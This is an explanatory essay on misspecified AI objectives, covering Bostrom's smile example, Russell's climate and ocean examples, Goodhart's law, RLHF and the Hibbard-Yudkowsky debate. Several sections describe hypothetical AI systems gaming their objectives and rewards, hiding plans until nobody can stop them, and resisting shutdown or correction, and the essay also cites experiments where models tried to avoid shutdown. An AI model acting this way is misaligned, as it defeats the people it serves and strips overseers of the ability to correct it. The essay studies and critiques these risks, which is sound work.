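# Smiling faces, forced peace and saving the planet: how AI objectives fail when the measure is not the goal

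## The three examples and the terms needed to discuss them

In artificial intelligence (AI), an objective is whatever designers tell or train a system to achieve. It can be a sentence in plain English, a mathematical formula or a running score. Designers can seldom write down everything they care about, so the objective usually refers to something they can measure. A system may then do very well on the measure but serve its designers badly. This problem, called misspecified objectives, is part of AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want.

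Three thought experiments illustrate the problem. In the first, someone asks a very capable AI to make people smile, and it fixes their faces into permanent smiles. In the second, someone asks it for peace, and it isolates every person from every other. In the third, someone asks it to save the planet, and it removes the people. Each request expresses a decent wish, but a number stands in for that wish, and a horrific outcome can still get a perfect score.

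| Request | Good intended | A plausible measure | The most extreme way to score | What the measure omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make people smile | Happiness, amusement | Hours of smiling per person | Paralyse or stimulate the facial muscles so that the smile never ends | What the person feels, and whether she agreed |
| Bring peace | Safe lives among other people | Violent deaths per year | Confine everyone alone | Freedom, company, justice |
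| Save the planet | A living world that people can go on living in | Carbon dioxide in the air, or species lost | Remove the people | The people |

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, has described the structure that the three examples share, in a passage that AI Impacts, a research group, keeps on its wiki. Suppose that n variables describe the world and that the objective depends on only k of them. A system that optimises the objective will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. In the smiles example, the objective depends on the position of a few facial muscles. It does not depend on whether the person is happy, can still eat or speak, or ever consented, so the system may set those variables to any value. An unmentioned attribute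 is something that people value but the objective does not refer to. Russell says that extreme values often follow, not that they always do, and much of the dispute over the three examples concerns when they follow.

### Smiles

The smile example comes from *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. The book is about what would happen if machines far exceeded human abilities in practically every field. In the eighth chapter, Bostrom considers an AI with the final goal "make us smile". John Danaher's commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) explains why the goal looks harmless. People think of jokes because innate and learned biases filter out stranger methods. A machine may lack those filters. If it compares methods only by how efficiently they produce smiles, paralysing everyone's facial muscles in a beaming position is a better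 method than telling jokes. If that method is forbidden, Bostrom's machine finds another, such as stimulating the part of the brain that controls those muscles.

Bostrom later retold the example in a TED talk, replacing paralysis with electrodes. *Bostrom should modify his standard reply*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, quotes the line about a computer "sticking electrodes into" people. In the talk, a weak AI makes its user smile by doing useful or amusing things, and only a far more capable one uses electrodes. Both have the same objective, but the more capable AI has more methods available.

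Producing smiles without happiness does not require superintelligence. The French neurologist Guillaume Duchenne did it in the middle of the nineteenth century by touching electrodes to people's faces, and he published the photographs in *Mécanisme de la physionomie humaine* (1862). His best-known subject was an old man with so little feeling in his face that the current hardly troubled him. Duchenne could make him grin broadly when he had no reason to smile. Duchenne argued that this grin differed from a spontaneous one because people can control the muscle that lifts the corners of the mouth, whereas the muscle around the eye contracts only with real pleasure. Psychologists still call a smile that involves both muscles a Duchenne smile. Even a measure that counted only Duchenne smiles could be met without happiness, because electric current can contract the eye muscle too.

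Smiles are only loosely related to happiness, even when nobody tries to influence them. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a research review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, found that people smile when happy, and scowl when angry, more often than chance would predict. It also found that the way people express a given emotion varies a great deal between cultures, between situations and even between people in the same situation, and that the same facial expression can accompany several different emotions. People also smile out of politeness and embarrassment, and happy people often keep a straight face.

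These two weaknesses differ in whether more data can help. More data can reduce the problem of a loose correlation, since over a million people and a year, those who smile more probably are somewhat happier. It can't fix the problem Duchenne's electrodes exposed, which is that a smile can be produced without what normally causes it. A system that only observes smiles faces the first problem, while one that tries to increase them has an incentive to exploit the second. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, had proposed as early as 2001 that machines learn to value human happiness partly from facial expressions, so smiles were a candidate objective before they were used as a warning.

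### Peace

The natural statistic for peace is a count of the dead. Conflict researchers use such counts routinely. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish project that supplies much of the field's data, records an armed conflict once fighting between organised parties, at least one of them a government, has killed 25 people in a calendar year. Suppose an AI has to bring all violent deaths, including homicides, down to zero and keep them there. It could confine every person alone, with food and medical care, so that nobody could reach anyone else to harm them. Killing everyone would also end violence eventually, but each killing would count as a violent death. The measure therefore protects people's lives but almost nothing else about how they live.

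The outcome also depends on what counts as violence. The World Health Organization classes suicide as self-directed violence. Under that definition, solitary confinement might well raise the total, and the machine would have a reason to add restraints or sedation.

Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist who helped found peace research, supplied the terms for describing what has gone wrong. In 1964 he distinguished negative peace, the absence of violence and war, from positive peace, which he described as the integration of human society. Universal isolation achieves negative peace completely but makes positive peace impossible. Five years later, in *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, he widened the definition of violence to include avoidable harm that social arrangements cause even when no one attacks the victim. If someone dies of tuberculosis when medicine could have saved him, Galtung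 counts it as violence. He called this kind of violence "structural" and made its absence part of positive peace. A count of violent deaths measures neither integration nor structural violence, so it could fall to zero in a society that Galtung would have called violent.

Unlike the smile, the isolation example has no identifiable author, and it is safest to treat it as an illustration, but there are similar examples. *Superintelligence 12*, an entry in an online reading group on Bostrom's book, traces the application of the idea to AI back to Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands". Williamson's humanoid robots have a directive to serve and obey people and to guard them from harm. They guard people so strictly that they take over every activity that carries a risk, until people have hardly anything left to do, and they operate on the brains of those who stay unhappy. Stuart Armstrong,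 an Oxford researcher, considers similar requests in his short book *Smarter Than Us* (2014), where a machine could again deliver safety by confining the people it is supposed to keep safe. Williamson and Armstrong both start from protection rather than peace, but the goals are similar because both describe bad events that should not happen, and people who can do very little also suffer few bad events.

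### The planet

Russell gives several versions of the third example, and the differences matter. In a New York Times opinion piece, Russell (2019) imagined a superintelligent climate control system tasked with restoring carbon dioxide to its preindustrial concentration. The system concludes that it should do this by reducing the human population to zero. He also used a climate example on BBC Radio 4, where he said that a machine with the wrong objective becomes "in effect, an enemy of the human race", as Sarah Wells reported for the magazine Inverse.

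In an example from his book *Human Compatible* (2019), people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it develops a catalyst that speeds up a chemical reaction between water and air. The reaction restores the oceans' former chemistry, but it also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people slowly suffocate.

In the climate version, the machine removes people because they keep it from reaching its target, whereas in the ocean version they are bystanders who play no part in its plan. The ocean version fits Russell's remark about variables better, because the objective refers to the acidity of seawater but not to atmospheric oxygen, which the easiest solution happens to deplete. The climate version leads to extinction only if we also assume that people would go on emitting or would interfere. Carbon dioxide stood at about 280 parts per million before industrialisation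 and now stands above 420. If all emissions stopped tomorrow, the concentration would fall only slowly, and part of the excess would stay in the air for thousands of years. Removing people would therefore end the increase without restoring the old level any time soon. A machine that had to reach the target would need to take carbon out of the air in any case, and it could do that with people still alive.

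The example works more smoothly if the machine's objective is to reduce species loss. Human activity causes most present extinctions, through farming, hunting, building and pollution, so removing people would greatly reduce future losses. A plain count of species would record the end of humanity as the loss of one species.

The three examples leave something out at different points. "Make people smile" names a stand-in for the good, since nobody wants smiles for their own sake. "Bring peace" names the good itself, and the omission comes when somebody chooses a count of violent deaths to measure it. "Save the planet" names part of what the speaker cares about and takes the rest for granted. A human listener would fill in what is missing in all three cases without noticing, because she knows what people who say such things want. A formula that counts violent deaths leaves no room for this kind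 of interpretation. One of the main disagreements is whether an advanced AI would be more like the listener or the formula.

### Midas, the genie and Wiener

The pattern is much older than computers. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Later stories about genies and enchanted brooms follow the same pattern. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, draws on the folklore of three wishes, where the third wish is always to undo the first two.

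The comparison can mislead in two ways. First, genies in stories often want to trick the person who makes the wish. As one participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 12* observes, the AI in these examples has no such intent. It does exactly what achieves the goal, and the damage is a side effect. Second, Midas can undo his wish. In Ovid's telling, he begs the god to take the gift back and washes it off in a river. Bostrom reserves the term malignant failure for failures that leave no second try. Most badly built systems simply do not work, and he notes that a malignant failure presupposes a great deal of success, because only an extraordinarily competent machine could bring one about.

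Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), applied the old stories to automation in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). If people use a machine whose operation they cannot effectively interfere with, he wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". His example resembles the peace request. A machine that learns strategy from war games will learn to win by the rules of the game. If those rules do not match what a country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of the country's survival.

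Wiener warned that a machine with the wrong purpose becomes dangerous when people cannot step in because it acts too fast or its actions are irrevocable. If people can step in, they can switch the faulty machine off and fix it. Later writers have disagreed about how likely it is that people will be unable to do so.

### The vocabulary

The terms in this field overlap, and writers use some of them loosely, so an example can help distinguish them. The makers of a household robot might want a family to be happy and reward the robot for every smile its camera registers. The objective is the number of smiles registered. That number is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the family's happiness, which is what the makers want.

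At first the robot tells jokes, and the smile count and the family's happiness rise together. Optimisation pressure is how hard and how widely the robot searches for ways to raise its score. Under light pressure it finds better jokes, but as the pressure increases it finds that tickling the children yields more smiles per minute than any joke, and it tickles them until they dread its approach. The count is still rising, but the family's happiness has started to fall. Overoptimisation means raising the proxy past the point where the true goal starts to decline, as the robot has done here.

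The tickling is also specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not intend. Suppose instead that the robot discovers during training that a magazine cover with a grinning face also sets off the smile detector, and learns to hold the cover in front of the camera all day. This is reward hacking in the narrow sense, which means specification gaming that exploits the reward signal during training. Many authors use "reward hacking" for both. In the extreme case, which Bostrom and others call wireheading, a machine takes control of the channel that carries its reward and sets the signal to its maximum.

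Perverse instantiation is Bostrom's term for satisfying a goal as stated in a way that defeats its purpose, as when the robot paralyses the family's faces. A solution can be surprising without being perverse. Designers often hope for solutions they did not foresee, and this is a large part of the reason for using AI. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators at first took for a mistake, and it went on to win the game. The move was not perverse, because it helped to win the game, which was the only purpose anyone had. To tell whether a result is perverse, one has to know the reason for the request, which the stated goal may not contain.

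Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking the goal once people use it as a target. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, formulated it in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

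Goodhart's formulation is weaker than Strathern's. He had in mind a relation between two statistics, such as interest rates and the amount of money in circulation, which holds while the authorities only observe it but tends to break down when they try to steer by it. Strathern extended the idea to performance measures in general and did not limit it to a tendency. Neither formulation specifies how quickly or how badly a measure fails, so Goodhart's law covers both a measure that becomes slightly less informative over ten years and one whose pursuit ends in catastrophe. Schools, hospitals and central banks have supplied examples for decades, nearly all of the milder kind.

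The claim that small errors can be ruinous is also called the fragility of value. It holds that optimising for slightly wrong human values yields a world of little or no value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who coined the phrase, argues in a passage Danaher quotes for IEET that dialling nine of the ten digits of his telephone number correctly does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to him. The analogy illustrates the claim but does not support it, since many things, such as maps and recipes, remain useful when they are 90% right.

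Some existing machines already have objectives with unmentioned attributes, though the stakes are much lower. Dorsa Sadigh, a roboticist at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that when people say what they want from a self-driving car, they tend to answer "collision avoidance". A car with this as its main objective drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. In San Francisco, Sadigh had often been stuck behind a self-driving car that had stopped to avoid something like a plastic bag in the wind. The objective omitted comfort and the patience of other drivers, and both suffered. But nothing forced those variables to an extreme, the people present could see the fault at once, and engineers could work on it.

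Recommendation systems are harder to interpret. They typically maximise clicks or viewing time as a proxy for what users value. Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that such systems will learn to manipulate people to make their clicking more predictable, and that this "may be contributing" to polarisation. The newspaper piece calls the effect on democracies disastrous, but the essay's more cautious wording is easier to defend. The essay cites a magazine article that Russell co-wrote for the claim about manipulation, and an incentive to change users' tastes does not show that a particular system has done so.

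### How a score becomes behaviour

The examples speak of "telling" an AI what to do, but most of the systems in this debate acquire their behaviour through training. The central method is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out behaviours and those that raise its score become more likely in future. Russell's essay gives the standard formal statement. Designers supply a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step, and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The system learns a policy, that is, a rule for choosing actions in each situation, that maximises the expected value of

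r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one.

In practice the policy is usually a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input into probabilities for each possible action. Suppose the household robot starts equally likely to joke or to tickle, and the detector registers a smile after four in ten jokes and seven in ten tickles. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that did better than average more probable. After thousands of attempts, the robot tickles almost every time. The children's enjoyment affects the training only through its effect on the smile detector.

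Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer to any question, so developers of language models turned to people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they begin with a model that has learned to predict text and often fine-tune it on good answers that people have written. The model then produces several answers to the same question, and human raters say which they prefer. The developers use many thousands of these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which outputs people will approve of. The reward model gives each answer a score, and a common formula converts the difference between two scores into a predicted probability that a rater will prefer one answer to the other. If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the predicted probability that a rater will prefer A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Finally, the language model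 answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting far from the model they started with, which limits how far training can push the language model towards answers that the reward model overrates.

RLHF puts one proxy on top of another. Raters' approval stands in for what is good for the user, but a rater may approve of an answer because it flatters her or sounds confident. The reward model's score stands in for the raters' approval, but it may be wrong about answers unlike any that raters have judged. Developers also train current models on rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes a set of tests. These rewards don't require a rater, although passing the tests is still a proxy for a program that works.

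All these methods use the score during training to change the numbers inside the network. The trained network has certain habits and abilities, and it may or may not contain anything like a desire for a high score. Bostrom's smiling machine and Russell's climate controller are different because both authors stipulate that the machine pursues the stated objective as its final goal. Both examples depend heavily on that stipulation, and some critics reject it outright.

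### Four views of the examples

Bostrom, Russell and Yudkowsky argue, in various forms, that the examples exaggerate a real route to disaster, in which an objective leaves something out and a sufficiently powerful system sacrifices it. Critics often reply that a machine intelligent enough to carry out such a plan would understand what people meant by the request, and so would not misread it. Other critics argue that training a system on a measure does not by itself make the system pursue that measure, so the examples depend on a kind of machine that present methods may never produce. Still others accept that proxies fail, but think they fail gradually and in familiar ways, as exam results and hospital targets do, so people have time to notice and correct them.

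## The case that an incomplete objective, pursued hard enough, ends in disaster

Bostrom imagines a machine that fixes people's faces into smiles, and designers who try to correct it by rewording its goal. They do this several times, and each time he looks for the most effective way to satisfy the new wording.

### Repairing "make us smile"

If the designers forbid the machine from interfering directly with the facial muscles, it instead manipulates the motor cortex, which controls them. Bostrom concludes that outward signs of satisfaction are a poor goal and turns to happiness itself. He supposes that the designers can define happiness in terms a computer can use, although nobody knows how to do this. Given the goal "make us happy", the machine implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains.

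If the goal is to maximise pleasure, even electrodes in the brain are inefficient. The machine could copy human minds onto computers, record one minute of ecstasy and replay it for ever, provided that the copies still count as "us". Bostrom also considers giving the machine a conscience by making its goal to avoid feeling guilty, but it then removes the part of itself that produces guilt.

The electrodes have a basis in experiment. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, psychologists at McGill University, reported implanting electrodes in rats' brains and putting each rat in a box with a lever that switched on a weak current. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, deep in the forebrain, pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour, and one pressed it more than 7,500 times in twelve hours. When the experimenters cut the current, the rat almost stopped pressing. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and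 Janet Lindy gave rats one hour a day to choose between a lever for food and a lever for stimulation, and some chose the stimulation and starved.

These rats pursued a signal that no longer had any connection with food, safety or anything else good for them. It is less clear whether they enjoyed it. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has argued that this kind of stimulation can make an animal want something intensely without liking it any more than before. If he is right, a machine that measured happiness by how eagerly people sought the current could get a perfect score from people who were enjoying nothing.

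In his TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom called his scenarios "cartoon examples" and did not expect things to go wrong in these ways. He drew the general lesson that anyone who builds a powerful optimiser for some objective must define that objective to include everything they care about. He also thinks a goal remains suspect even when nobody can find a perverse way to satisfy it, because a superintelligent machine would search better than its designers did. Danaher, in his commentary for IEET, admits he does not know what to make of this. It is hard to say how far-fetched a possibility has to be before designers may ignore it.

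### The same repairs for peace and the planet

Bostrom did not work through the other two requests, but his method applies to them easily. Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won't Kill Us* describes the film villain Ultron, who wants to save the world by eradicating humanity, as an example of what Bostrom might call perverse instantiation. The sequences below are illustrations, and nobody has shown that a real system would choose these solutions.

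| Objective | A solution that still scores well |
|---|---|
| As few violent deaths as possible | Confine everyone alone |
| The same, but confine nobody | Sedate everyone |
| The same, but confine and sedate nobody | Settle people too far apart to meet |
| The same, but also let people live where they like | Give each person a robot guard that pins them down at the first sign of anger |
| As few extinctions as possible | Remove the people |
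| The same, but kill nobody | Prevent all births and wait |
| The same, but kill nobody and leave births alone | Move everyone into a few sealed cities |
| The same, but also let people live where they like | Keep a few caged breeding pairs of every species, so that none counts as extinct |

Each repair bans a method without adding the missing value to the objective. If confinement is banned but the objective still gives freedom no weight, the machine finds another way to take freedom away. The solutions do become milder, though. Life under a robot guard is far from peace, and a planet of cages is far from a living world, but either is better than extinction. The sequences of repairs make it plausible that a list of bans will miss the intended outcome, but they do not establish that the outcome after many repairs is still a catastrophe.

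### Why the result is extreme

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Edge instantiation*, argues that maximising pushes a machine towards a particular kind of odd result. The highest-scoring solution often lies at the edge of the range of possible solutions, and people may find it a very unnatural case of what they had in mind, or not a case of it at all. He calls this edge instantiation, and treats it as a special case of Bostrom's perverse instantiation. Ambiguity alone would not produce this tendency. A machine that picked at random among all the things that could count as a smile might pick something odd, but it would not favour any particular kind of oddness.

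His main example is a reply to Hibbard's proposal that machines learn about happiness from smiling faces. If such a machine accepted anything that looked like a smiling face, Yudkowsky argued, it would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular ones. Simple arithmetic explains why they would be tiny. Suppose the machine has a fixed mass of material M and uses a mass m for each face. The number of faces it can make is

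N = M/m

The number of faces, N, rises whenever the mass of each face, m, falls, so the machine makes every face as small as its definition of a face allows. From a tonne of material it could make a thousand faces of one kilogram each, or a billion of one milligram. A face built from ten thousand carbon atoms would weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ grams, and the same tonne would yield about 5 × 10²⁴ of them. Nobody asked for small faces, but the machine shrinks them because the material in a large face could make more small ones.

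Russell described the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a short contribution to the website Edge. When a system optimizes an objective that depends on only k of n variables, it often pushes the others to extremes. In the faces example, n is 2 (the number of faces and the mass of each), and k is 1 because only the number counts. Researchers have since developed the remark into theorems with exact conditions.

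The faces also show why Russell wrote "often". Mass goes to an extreme because mass and number compete for the same material. If the objective also leaves out colour, and every pigment takes the same resources to make, the machine has no reason to prefer any particular colour. Pursuing an objective can even increase a variable it omits. A reply to the forum post *On the fragility of values* points out that people do not set out to maximise carbon dioxide but still produce a great deal of it as a by-product of things they do want. Similarly, an objective that counts smiles would promote happiness as long as making people happy was the easiest way to make them smile, and would become dangerous when an easier way appeared.

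*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that Russell's claim is probably true when a system pushes the variables in its objective to values that would not occur naturally, but may be false when those variables need only reach plausible values. Asking for a few more smiles this week than last might therefore be harmless, even though asking for as many as possible is not. By this test, the goal of peace is dangerous if the target is zero deaths for all time, which no human society has come near. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a system that seeks as much human safety as possible will drive human freedom to zero, because free people can always hurt themselves or one another, so any freedom lowers the system's score.

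### Why bans lead to the next-worst thing

Suppose a machine ranks all its possible solutions by score. A ban removes some of the top entries, and the machine takes the best one left. That solution is likely to resemble the banned one, since it exploits the same omission and scores almost as high. Yudkowsky calls this the nearest unblocked strategy. It explains why Bostrom's machine moves from the facial muscles to the motor cortex instead of going back to telling jokes.

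Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone asks a machine to fill a cauldron, and it floods the workplace because its objective gives more credit for more water. The owner then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material in total. It stays within the limit but builds other machines, which build more machines that flood the workplace.

Next the owner changes the objective so that four buckets of water earn the full score and more water earns nothing. The machine may still calculate that extra helpers would raise the probability of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.99%, because a helper might break down or somebody might remove some water. A goal with a ceiling can therefore still reward extreme measures, since a machine can nearly always become a little more certain of having reached it. Yudkowsky thinks designers need either an objective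 that covers everything people value or a machine that optimises less hard or avoids large effects. He called building either kind of machine an open problem.

A flooded workplace is only a nuisance, because the owner can switch the machine off and mop the floor. Bostrom's argument that a machine could cause a disaster relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. A machine cannot fill cauldrons or make people smile once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More resources would also help it with either task. In Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), Bostrom gives the example of a machine that makes paper clips, which might get rid of people early on because they could turn it off, and could also use the atoms in their bodies.

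Early testing may not reveal the problem. As Yudkowsky points out, a smile-seeking machine would appear to work as intended while it was too weak to produce smiles except by making people happy. By the time it could use other methods, it might be too powerful to correct. This account is coherent, but it also means that a long record of good behaviour is weak evidence against the theory, so the case has to rest on its premises.

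### The premises, and the fragility of value

The argument assumes that the machine searches far beyond the methods people would think of and can carry out what it finds. A machine that considered only jokes as a way to make people smile would never arrive at using electrodes.

Another premise is that human values are complex. Yudkowsky accepts that if they were simple, designers could write them down in full, and the highest-scoring outcome would be the one people wanted.

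The argument also assumes that the machine isn't built to care about what people meant. Bostrom and Yudkowsky base this on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a machine of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Bostrom's machine may understand that nobody meant it to use electrodes. But its goal is to make people happy as its code defines happiness, so it uses that understanding only to serve the goal, for instance by hiding its plans until nobody can stop it.

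Yudkowsky defends the complexity premise in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, reprinted on the website Read the Sequences. He claims that a future not shaped by a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". He would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could not begin to understand, but he argues that such a galaxy would not come about by accident, because most possible goals would not lead anyone to create it.

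Yudkowsky supports this by removing one human value at a time. Suppose a mind has nearly all of them but lacks boredom, the desire not to keep doing the same thing. It might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might care about good feelings but not about whether they correspond to anything real, so it would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. A third might make real discoveries but place no value on conscious experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them. He says he does not know whether this last case is possible.

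Yudkowsky claims less than his title suggests, only that more than one possible omission would ruin everything, not that every omission would. He also says that the full defence depends on about three quarters of his earlier posts, so the essay mostly states a conclusion and illustrates it. The illustrations also depend on the reader's own values. A utilitarian who thinks that pleasure is the only good might regard endless repetition of the best experience as an excellent future. And all three minds in the illustrations control the whole future and optimise it without limit, whereas a person who never got bored would not destroy the value of the world around her.

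*On the fragility of values* argues that the fragile step is defining human values, which are reasonably robust once someone has fully spelled them out. It concludes that a machine pursuing a complete statement of those values plus some unrelated goal could still produce a good world, as long as the unrelated goal did not carry too much weight. That supports Yudkowsky's worry about omissions but weakens the telephone-number analogy, since a correct number with an extra digit at the end may still connect.

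### Which premise the critics deny

Some critics doubt that real machines would search so hard. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 12*, one participant cites the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people settle for an option that is good enough, rather than look for the best one, and then turn to the next problem. The participant expects sensibly designed machines to do the same, because weighing every consideration in a single score would take far too much computing. Another replies that people work this way because evolution made them messy, and that designers could give a machine one clear objective. Both may be right, since such a machine could be possible to build but impractical.

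Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, questions whether a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power, according to another entry in the reading group, *Superintelligence 8*. A machine might think of the electrodes without being able to install eight billion sets of them. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) also rejects the view that getting a machine to behave ethically is especially difficult. On this view, human values may still be complex, but their complexity is not much of an obstacle.

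In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) disputes the assumption that a machine would not care what its programmers meant. He points out that even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long that could never hold paper. Programmers cannot settle every such question in advance, so a machine with a complex final goal would have to learn what its goal is. Learning requires some standard of correctness, and Petersen proposes overall coherence among the machine's beliefs and aims. He thinks that a machine reasoning in this way could arrive at ethics. He concedes that coherence alone may not be enough, and cites Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering. The argument is also less reassuring about simple goals, such as "maximise the number on this smile detector", which programmers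 could specify without leaving the machine much to learn.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted by the reading group, accepts that intelligence does not determine goals. He denies that an intelligent machine would want to dominate anyone, and says people fear this because they project "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. But Bostrom's machine seeks control because it helps make people smile, not out of a desire to dominate. Pinker would need to show that control would not help, or that the machine could settle for less.

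### The case in 2025

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, is the bluntest recent statement of the case. Yudkowsky and Soares worry less about badly worded wishes than about training itself, which they expect to give systems goals even stranger than the measures used in it. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich sugar, after which people invented sweeteners without calories. They argue that a superhuman system could satisfy almost any such goals better without people around, that people would lose the conflict, and that governments should therefore halt the race to build one. Their case that people would lose relies heavily on analogies and a fictional story about an AI called Sable, which help readers imagine a defeat but cannot show how probable it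 is.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, reach a similar warning by a more technical route. They begin with the common belief that a trained model satisfies the objective its developers trained it on, and they use a standard result from learning theory to reject it. The shortfall between the trained model and the best possible one is

total shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

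Approximation error arises because a network of limited size cannot represent every solution. Estimation error arises because developers train on a finite sample of the situations the model will meet. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best settings. None of these errors can be negative, so the model satisfies its objective perfectly only if all three are zero, and in practice none is.

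Even a perfect model would satisfy only a proxy for human preferences, because nobody can express those preferences completely in a formula. Maier and colleagues draw on recent mathematical work on the gap between a proxy and the true goal. If very large gaps are common enough compared with very good outcomes, optimising harder increasingly selects cases where the proxy is badly wrong, and performance on the true goal starts to fall. They add that instrumental convergence would lead a capable system to resist correction, and conclude that developers need a "principled limit" on how far they optimise general-purpose AI.

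Maier and colleagues argue well that errors will exist. But the errors may be tiny, and engineers build safe bridges that never match their drawings exactly, so the argument depends on how large the errors can become. Maier and colleagues say that nobody can measure this in advance for a general-purpose system, and that the mathematical results hold only for particular families of distributions. They still treat the harmful case as a plausible default, because a proxy for human preferences leaves many dimensions free to go wrong. That is a reasonable guess, but it is the same guess Russell and Yudkowsky make about omitted variables, and the mathematics does not confirm it. Maier and colleagues also assume instrumental convergence rather than prove it, although they cite experiments in which models tried to avoid shutdown or modification.

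The argument from Maier and colleagues gives developers a reason to limit optimisation, which they could do by stopping training early, with a safety margin, or by building models too small to be optimised beyond a certain point. But developers would have to measure any safety margin from the point where performance on the true goal begins to fall, and Maier and colleagues hold that nobody can locate that point beforehand.

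## The reply that an intelligent system would understand what was meant

Many readers' first objection to Bostrom's example is that a machine able to rebuild the world to produce smiles should also be able to work out that nobody wanted that. Hibbard raised this objection in 2006, eight years before *Superintelligence* came out, to defend his own plan for machines that would care about people.

### Hibbard and the molecular smiley faces

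Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin, wanted to protect people by giving machines good motives, because he thought laws for machines would always be ambiguous. His 2001 paper proposed two steps, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories* (2008). Developers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then "hard-wire the result of this learning" into more intelligent machines as their emotional values. Human happiness would reinforce a machine's most recent behaviour, and unhappiness would discourage it. The machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness and value those predictions, which would give it a reason to consider more than their immediate reactions.

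Yudkowsky answered this plan with his galaxy of tiny molecular smiley faces. He used it in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited, and circulated a draft of the chapter in 2006.

In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), an email to several mailing lists, Hibbard answered that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than any living person. He wrote that Yudkowsky should not assume "such a poor implementation of my idea". In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), a page on his website, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself, because the example needs a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

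Yudkowsky accepted that a superintelligence could tell the two apart. Any computer can do that by checking whether the pixels differ. It is much harder to sort images into smiles and non-smiles the way people would, because nothing in an image records which group it belongs to.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with a story about the US Army that he has never traced to a source. Researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of empty forest, and it sorted 100 new photographs without a mistake. When the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky argued that a network the size of a planet, given the same photographs, would have failed in the same way.

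*Magical Categories* applies the story to smiles. Suppose the training data contain three human smiles, labelled as positive examples, and some frowns, cats and vehicles, labelled as negative. The concept "human smiles" fits these labels. So does "human smiles and molecular smiley faces", because the data contain no molecular faces. Simple counting shows how many other concepts would fit. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so the number of possible images is

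N = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶

A concept sorts each of these images into one of two groups, so there are 2ᴺ possible concepts. Each labelled example rules out half of those that remain. After a million different examples, 2ᴺ⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ concepts still fit the data perfectly, and the training method determines which one the network learns. Researchers call a method's tendency to favour some of these concepts over others its inductive bias.

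Hibbard replied that people face the same difficulty and still agree on most classifications, and that nearly everyone would say that a molecular smiley face is not a human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if its developers rewarded it for agreeing with them. But agreement would then be a proxy for what the developers wanted. Yudkowsky had already suggested that such a machine might produce molecular speakers saying "Yes! Good job!"

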